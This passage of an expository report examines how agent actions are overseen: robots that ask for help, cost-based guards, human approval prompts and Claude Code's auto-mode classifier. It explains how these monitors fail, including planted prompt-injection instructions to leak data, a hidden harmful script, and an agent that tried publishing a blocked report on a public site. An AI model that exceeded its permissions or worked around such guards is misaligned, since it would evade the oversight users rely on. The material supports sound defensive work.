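To interpret these probabilities, the developers need *calibration cases*, which are past situations where they know the correct option. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly. For *N* cases and a target error rate ε, the threshold is the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean "round up". With 99 cases and a 10% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 =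 90.

Suppose that score is 0.8. In a new situation, the set includes every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are in the set and the robot asks which one the user means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85, it is the only option in the set and the robot goes ahead.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, in which case the set includes the correct option. If the person always picks the correct option when asked, the robot chooses correctly in at least 90% of cases.

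That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the rate for a particular set typically varies by about three percentage points either way, so an unlucky developer could get 85%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave them 99% confidence of reaching their target. For tasks with several steps, they scored each calibration case by its worst step so the guarantee covers the whole task.

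In the kitchen trials, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85% and a rate of 62% when it never asked for help. It asked in 67% of trials. In tests without the robot, a weaker model, GPT-3.5, also reached the target but needed help in 86% of cases. With a worse model, the robot asks more often, but the guarantee still holds. However, a robot that asks about two out of three instructions is not very autonomous, and its questions could tire the person on whom the guarantee depends.

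### What the guarantee leaves out

Like the statistical bounds described earlier, the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the tested ones. If developers calibrate a robot in an office kitchen and then move it to a workshop, the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

It also assumes that the person answers correctly. A distracted user who picks the metal bowl causes a fire. The method also defines the correct option as the one that achieves the user's goal, even if that option is unsafe. If both bowls are metal, asking the person to choose between them won't help unless the person notices the danger and stops the robot. If the user wants something harmful, a set that contains only the harmful action satisfies the guarantee.

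The guarantee also does not cover errors in the description of the scene or in the robot's movements. In the kitchen trials, 87% of plans were acceptable, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks.

Finally, a 10% error target counts all errors equally, whether the agent puts a bottle in the wrong bin or starts a fire. The method doesn't limit what share of those errors are serious.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so that the robot needs to ask for help less often. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on both measures, but it doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

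### Putting a cost on each mistake

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, starts from the costs instead. An instruction to a robot can be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the operator states how bad each response would be in each case. Derner uses these values:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

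The guard estimates the probability of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected loss. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19, or about 95%. It refuses when that probability is below 40% and asks a person when it is in between.

These penalties would also change the decision in the earlier Safety Sentry example. If we take its probabilities to be 0.45 for clear, 0.15 for ambiguous and 0.40 for unsafe, executing has an expected penalty of 8.75, refusing 2.25 and asking 1.25, so the guard would ask.

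This works only if the probabilities are reliable. CATWAY samples the model's answer ten times, has the model rate the instruction's ambiguity, feasibility and risk, and combines the answers and ratings with a formula fitted to household instructions. The ratings matter because the ten answers are often unanimous, which gives the guard the same estimate for easy and doubtful cases. If that estimate is below the threshold, the guard never executes anything. This happened with two of six model configurations when the guard used the answers without the ratings.

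In tests, the guard executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. By the usual statistical bound, its miss rate on similar instructions is probably below about 2%. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties, and an agent with no guard. In two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, its penalty was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons and never significantly higher. These tests used written instructions and three small models, and no robot carried out the actions. The guard also needs eleven model responses for each decision, compared with one for a plain prompt.

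The values in the table are the operator's preferences and don't account for how often people catch unsafe actions. The penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction reflects the risk that the person insists on it. If people often approve unsafe actions, this penalty should be much higher, and the guard will then refuse more often and ask less often.

### A planner that abstains

Sometimes an agent can consult someone or something other than its user. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a planner that recommends how to recover a computer network after an attack. When its predictions are inconsistent, the planner abstains and gets feedback from an expert or a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the network where it can try an action.

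At each step, a language model proposes three actions and predicts how much longer the recovery would take after each one. The planner turns the spread of these predictions into a consistency score:

λ = exp(−(β/*N*) · Σ(*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²)

Here *N* is the number of proposed actions, *T*ᵢ is the predicted time after action *i*, *T̄* is the average and β is a constant, set to 0.9. If all the predictions agree, the score is 1. If the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 further actions, the score is about 0.82. The planner abstains at 0.9 or below, so even this small disagreement makes it seek feedback. The feedback goes into the model's next prompt, and the model proposes three new actions. Once the score is above 0.9, the planner recommends the action with the shortest predicted time.

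The threshold comes from a calculation much like KnowNo's. Hammar and colleagues collected 100 cases in which the planner would have chosen a useless or harmful action, such as patching a vulnerability that didn't exist. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of similar cases should pass. The share of recommended actions that are bad can still exceed 5%, because it also depends on how often the model proposes bad actions. The planner also tries again after each abstention, which gives bad actions more chances to pass.

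Agreement is only indirect evidence that an action is good. If the model wrongly identifies a vulnerability in a server, it may propose three useless patches and predict the same recovery time for each. The agreement score would then be 1, so the planner would not consult the twin.

On records of 25 incidents, abstaining reduced the share of useless or harmful actions from 6% to 2%. Recovery took 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for the best of three larger models without the planner, though training on security tasks may explain part of that difference. The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary.

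An unnecessary request to a digital twin does little harm, because it doesn't tire or interrupt a person. The earlier inequality still applies, with *c* as the burden of running the test and *d* as the chance that the test exposes the harm. For a firewall change that might cut off a hospital's records system, a good twin could have a lower *c* and a higher *d* than a hurried expert. For the branches, *d* is close to zero, because a trial run can't show what the user wanted.

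## How well do people catch dangerous actions?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the person refuses the dangerous action. The chance that they refuse (*d* in the previous section's rule) is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody records which approved actions were dangerous. An experimenter can instead plant a dangerous command and record whether people refuse it.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

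Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points.

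Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop could be because testers who were hasty from the start reached their fiftieth prompt sooner and so may have made up more of the late group. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because five out of six testers approved the command even when they had answered few prompts.

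Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

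The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Asking them to review every command the classifier allowed would therefore have added little protection.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be with their own projects. They would not have lost their own data if a command wiped the study's disk, and some may have approved it because they assumed the environment was disposable. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake, such as deleting the wrong branches, can look routine.

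It is also unclear how much the testers resembled Claude Code's users. They are described as professional testers in the text of Anthropic's article, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post of the same name, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check whether they resembled those Anthropic built the classifier to block. It also doesn't report false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this test.

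These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular person, such as an engineer who knows they are about to change a live database.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's figure in March 2026 was 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate is weak evidence for it.

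Suppose that a share π of prompts is dangerous, and that a reviewer has a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*. The share of prompts that the reviewer approves is:

*A* = (1 − π)(1 − *f*) + π*m*

If one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous action and 3% of the harmless ones approves 96.9% of prompts. A reviewer who refuses the same 3% but misses every dangerous action approves 97.0%. The approval rate is therefore nearly the same whether a reviewer catches all the dangerous actions or none of them. A rise in the rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive or that the agent began to propose better actions.

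Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, a much higher share than for single commands. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, since a plan is written in ordinary language and concerns things the user has opinions about. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a sound one just to have it revised.

Attention also does not guarantee independent judgment. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. 86% of the time, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favor. The trial concerned choices of method, not permission to act, but it is a reason to doubt that having people approve plans would solve the problem of inattentive approval.

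Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue than their clicks, because a setting can record a decision to stop the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or contact a server. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off. Human approval covers almost none of these users' agents' actions, however attentive the users are.

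Some of them may have good reasons. A user who runs the agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it can reasonably do without prompts.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

More experienced users of the agent approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rise from about 5% to about 9% of work steps.

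Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That fits the numbers, but some of the rise follows from how the software works, since a user who is prompted before each action can stop the agent by refusing instead of interrupting. People who dislike the agent's habits may also have quit before their 750th session, which would change who is left in the experienced group.

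Developers seem to interrupt coding agents mainly to keep the work on track, rather than to stop dangerous actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

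### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers who read an agent's code closely also read its permission requests closely. They asked about seven types of action, from accessing the internet to running destructive commands. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

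Catching dangerous actions matters because some harm never appears in the code. An agent can read a password file or delete a database and still hand over a program that passes every review.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't approve actions more carefully either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These survey associations don't show that awareness makes developers careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

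Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly which lines have changed, less often approved four types of action without looking closely, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. A diff gives the reader something definite to check, unlike a bare request to run a command. But developers who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) asked practitioners how they handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Roughly three quarters said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request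 is unexpected.

If people behaved the way they say they do, most of Anthropic's testers should have noticed a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding task. Either the artificial setting made the testers less attentive, or people overestimate how careful they are, or both.

The interviews also suggest why past approvals are a poor guide to what someone wants. One participant was concerned about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. A system that learned from such approvals would learn to allow actions that people hadn't properly considered.

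### Showing what the action would do

If prompts fail because they are hard to judge, a better approval screen might help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with actions that are dangerous because of the steps before them.

In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. Only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can tell that sending it breaks the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, as opposed to a *local* one, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which is evident from the request itself.

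Eighty volunteers, recruited through social media, were each given one of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them violations, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen displayed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
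| The same, with the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last screen shows the user's restriction word for word and the exact transfer. Just above the buttons, it shows the transfer's effect: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." That statement links to the logged steps behind it, but the volunteer still has to decide whether the restriction forbids the transfer.

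Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the study is too small to establish this. After adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Volunteers also decided about five seconds faster with the last screen.

The gain also depended on the type of violation. Volunteers approved fewer local violations with the arranged screen than with the log (7 of 40 instead of 10) and fewer cumulative ones (22 of 80 instead of 29). When the violation involved a chain of dependent steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. These groups are small and overlap, so the results are hints at most.

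If the same rates held in the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, people using the best screen instead of the plainest would catch about six more dangerous actions but would also refuse about 57 more harmless ones. Fifty decisions would take them about 28 minutes instead of 14.

It is doubtful that the rates would hold when violations are rarer, because half of the requests in this study were violations. Even with the plainest screen, volunteers refused 45% of the violations, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's test, where a single dangerous command appeared among ordinary ones. The two tests also involved different people and actions, but the comparison suggests that expecting danger may matter as much as the design of the screen. Hossain and colleagues name habituation as the main risk when violations are rare, and nobody has yet tested their screen in that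 situation.

The statements on the screen are also only as accurate as the software that traces each file's origin. The study ensured that its statements were correct, but in a separate test the tracing software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to classify the other six. A reviewer who saw a reassuring statement in one of the seven missed cases would have less reason to look further than a reviewer who saw no statement. Whatever the screen shows, each approval must be tied to the exact action that runs, so that any later change to the command, file or recipient requires a new approval.

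### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people settle some decisions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software.

Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing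 information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model first, then the participant | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action did. The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

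The reason is that participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant wanted to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. The clearest missed opportunity was reading private data, where "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any necessary actions, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so "ask" was a sensible choice.

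It is less clear why these participants then approved overreach 67% of the time when asked about it, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Selection explains some of the difference, because people who would have refused had sometimes chosen "never" and so received no prompt. But the 39.6% in the table already includes everything that "never" blocked, so selection can't explain why the total is lower. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't test that idea, though participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

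Overreach isn't always harmful. When participants' own rules triggered a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight, all 31 approved the call, and they may have been glad of it. Other approvals are harder to defend. In the same group, 17 of 29 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, compared with 12 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action.

The second group, which got eight fewer harmless prompts, blocked no more overreach than the group that got all 18. Cutting the number of prompts may therefore not be enough to restore attention lost to approval fatigue. The sessions took about 11 minutes, however, so fewer prompts could still help over a working day.

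### "Always allow", within limits

Yan's categories were broad, and participants had to choose before they had seen any requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers narrower rules when a request arises.

Suppose an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices. An ordinary prompt offers "allow once" or "always allow", and the second choice would also let the agent search the user's whole home directory later. ConLeash lets the user limit the permission to the file or folder being searched, and it asks again if the agent later tries to search somewhere else. Users can also state fixed prohibitions in plain words, which the system enforces without asking.

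Sixteen people tried both kinds of prompt. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Because of these choices, 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. It enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

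These results measure how many people used and liked the narrower rules, not how many dangerous actions they caught. A narrow rule limits what a careless "always allow" can permit. But when the agent goes beyond the rule, the system asks the same person to decide, and only 3 of the 16 participants said before the study that they read prompts carefully. A prohibition gives firmer protection because it leaves no prompt to approve.

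Together with Yan's study, these results suggest that people will commit to a rule when it is narrow and they are looking at a concrete case. The two studies differ in many ways, including their participants and tasks, so a direct comparison of broad and narrow rules would give stronger evidence.

### Where a person should still decide

Anthropic recommends that users still review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on, themselves. Such a review can be worthwhile even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands, while the classifier missed 11%. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of destroying data that would take 12,000 minutes of work to rebuild. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, a two-minute review saves an average of 16 minutes of rebuilding work. At the 5% catch rate found late in a session, it still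 saves six minutes.

But more than 100 of the 120 minutes of expected loss remain in either case, so the prompt is no substitute for a backup.

A person also has knowledge and authority that no classifier can supply. To answer "local branches only?", the user just has to say what they want, which people are much better placed to do than to spot a trick in a command.

Some dangers are likely to get past both kinds of reviewer. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than asking for constant approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. He describes a software package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, but the program that fetches them steals data. A developer would probably approve that command too. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that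 less depends on anyone's judgment.

When people still review actions, software should choose carefully which ones they see. Hossain and colleagues propose sending a person the cases that their tracing software can't decide, and telling them what evidence is missing. In their test of 120 violations and 120 harmless actions, the person would have faced eight questions instead of 240, six of them about violations. The person would never have seen the seven violations that the software missed. In ordinary use, violations would be far rarer, so most questions would concern harmless actions, but there would still be few questions.

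Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also state whether an action can be undone, and how, so that people know when a mistake would be permanent. They also describe an interviewee who denied several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A "deny" button doesn't show whether the person means "don't open this password file" or "don't do anything that requires my password".

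## Can a model do the approver's job?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, the *classifier*, decides whether a proposed action may run, so the user gets few approval prompts. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. Auto mode is the best-documented guard of this kind in wide use. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges the main agent's requests to act outside the sandbox.

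### Fixed rules, a quick filter and a second look

Most actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow reads, searches and edits to files inside the project, since the user can review and reverse those edits through version control. The user's "allow" rules also apply, but auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

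The classifier first answers with a single word, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same text again, with the final instruction changed to have it reason before deciding. Only this second answer can block the action. The reasoning step, which is slow and uses more compute, is therefore limited to the few actions flagged in the first step.

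The text includes more than twenty rules about what to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders, disabling logs or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. It also lists exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares, and names trusted services. Users can edit all three lists. Unlike Safety Sentry, the classifier has no "ask" verdict, so after a block the agent has to decide whether to ask the user.

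### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the results because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to post the agent's passwords to a web address, the classifier doesn't receive that instruction, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the post.

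Anthropic also tested the classifier with more and less input. It did worse on a test set of overeager actions when the input included the explanations and results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have found the name in a list or made it up. Auto mode now fills some of these gaps with facts that the harness collects. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it, and gives the result to the classifier. In other cases the agent has to make its command clearer. If it proposes to delete a folder identified only by a variable, and the conversation doesn't show which folder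 that is, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the path.

### How often it was wrong

In March, Anthropic reported results on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees, real overeager actions, and synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
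| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the filter had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. An agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls would trigger 40 false alarms instead of 850. This is probably worth the extra misses if users would otherwise switch the guard off.

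The false-alarm rate is fairly precise for Anthropic's own staff, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. It may be higher at companies whose internal services the classifier isn't set up to treat as trusted. The miss rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

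In the branch example, a classifier that made this mistake would correctly identify the deletion as irreversible but then take "clean up old branches" as consent to delete the remote ones.

Anthropic lists this deletion among the actions that auto mode should block, but it describes similar cases that the classifier missed. When a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of changes submitted for review), the classifier treats this as permission for a *force push*, which overwrites the history stored on the server. It also sometimes treats approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

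Under the current documentation, a user consents only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers only one action. Auto mode also has *hard denies*, which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders. These rules leave less to interpretation, but a model still has to apply them.

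The classifier also has to interpret prohibitions. If the user says "don't push", it should block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But it rereads the ban from the conversation each time it checks an action, so the ban can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a "deny" rule, which the harness enforces without using a model.

### The same refund, with and without permission

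*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guards respond to consent at all by keeping the action the same and changing only the permission. Each of its fifty scenarios pairs one operation with four versions of the evidence about who authorised it. Two versions make the operation lawful and two make it forbidden.

For example, an employee authorized to refund up to $100 may approve a $75 refund, but not after a manager has withdrawn that authority. A guard that always blocks or always allows refunds gets half of the cases wrong.

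The test set had 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. It did not include auto mode, but it covered eight other guards:

| Guard | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Lawful operations allowed (of 80) | No usable answer (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
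| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Two guards made no errors, so a model can base its verdict on authorisation when it is given the policy and the evidence. By the usual statistical bound, their miss rates on similar cases could still be nearly 4%, and possibly higher because the cases come from only 40 scenarios. The cases are also clearer than much of what happens in a coding session. Each comes with a written policy, which the request to clean up old branches did not, and three security specialists working separately agreed on 186 of the full set of 200.

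Qwen3Guard did badly because it screens for harmful content, and the text of a forbidden refund is as harmless as the text of a permitted one.

The experiment also showed that a broken guard can look safe. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to set out its findings in a structured format, it allowed no forbidden operations, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. The software couldn't parse 125 of the model's 160 replies and blocked the operation each time, including 58 of the 80 forbidden ones. When the software forced the model to produce valid output, the guard allowed 71 lawful operations and still no forbidden ones. In three later runs with more random sampling, the repaired guard allowed six, zero and three forbidden operations.

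Adding a stricter reviewer can do more harm than good. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access-control rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree removed the one wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests.

### Harm hidden in a script

Even a classifier that judges consent perfectly can be wrong about what a command does. For example, auto mode's classifier can't read a script that was already in the project, because the harness removes the results of file reads from the classifier's input. It can read a script that the agent wrote, because the text appears in the agent's tool calls.

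Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a common command that deletes a program's old build files and rebuilds the program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of their two example projects it also deletes the source code.

They built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for an agent that needed no approval. On SABER, a broader set of coding tasks by other researchers, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. These comparisons are rough because the agent without approval ran in a different harness and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's classifier.

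Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a container that it can restore. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections the command attempted, then gives a short report to a model that decides whether to keep the result. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model, harm fell to 6.9% on the hidden-tool tasks and 10.0% on SABER.

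The hidden-tool tasks suit Caper because Wu and colleagues designed them around effects that the command doesn't reveal, so the harmless twins give better evidence of what the report adds. In Caper's own set-up, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had the full conversation but no report, and 1.0% when it had the report. Asking the model to predict the effects didn't help, as it still blocked 61.8%.

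Caper's reviewer reads tool results, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who planted text to mislead the reviewer. Caper also can't take back data that has left the machine, so the container has no network access.

### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is supposed to look for a safer approach. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do next.

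After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary approval prompts until the user approves an action. In March, if no user was present to respond, Claude Code ended the run. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing hours of work to a false alarm, but gives a persistent agent more chances to find a version of the action that the classifier allows.

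OpenAI likewise reports that Codex often finds a safer approach after a rejection. Its Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives and stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than manual mode. As with human reviewers, the approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous requests Auto-review catches.

A guard can also help the agent revise its plan. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox. Refusing the task stops the attack, but the user gets no summary. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, whose guard can answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". "Update" means that the task is legitimate but the plan has been contaminated. The guard then explains the problem, the agent writes a new plan, and the guard checks it. The agent gets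 at most three such attempts, and nothing runs until the guard answers "proceed".

The researchers trained a small model to do the approver's job, using examples labelled by GPT-5.4, and tested it with four agents under attack. With the model in place, attackers achieved their goal in 10.42% of cases, compared with 74.45% without a guard. The agents completed the user's original task in 68.60% of cases, up from 28.45%.

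The same small model without the special training was stricter. It let only about 5.5% of attacks succeed, but the agents completed 26.4% of the original tasks. Training the guard to ask for revisions let the agents complete about 42 more tasks in every hundred, but about five more attacks in every hundred succeeded. That is worthwhile if the attacks do limited damage, but not if a single successful attack could empty a bank account.

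The benefit also depends on the agent. When the planted instructions were in tool results, the guard raised GPT-5.1's task completion only from 70.42% to 72.75%, though it cut successful attacks from 27.43% to 11.37%. In a sample of plans the guard sent back, 93% needed only one revision. But every check adds a call to the guard, and every revision adds a call to the agent.

### Matching the human approver

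Anthropic published further tests when it made auto mode the default. In a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The 7% figure includes some attacks that Anthropic had used to improve it. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

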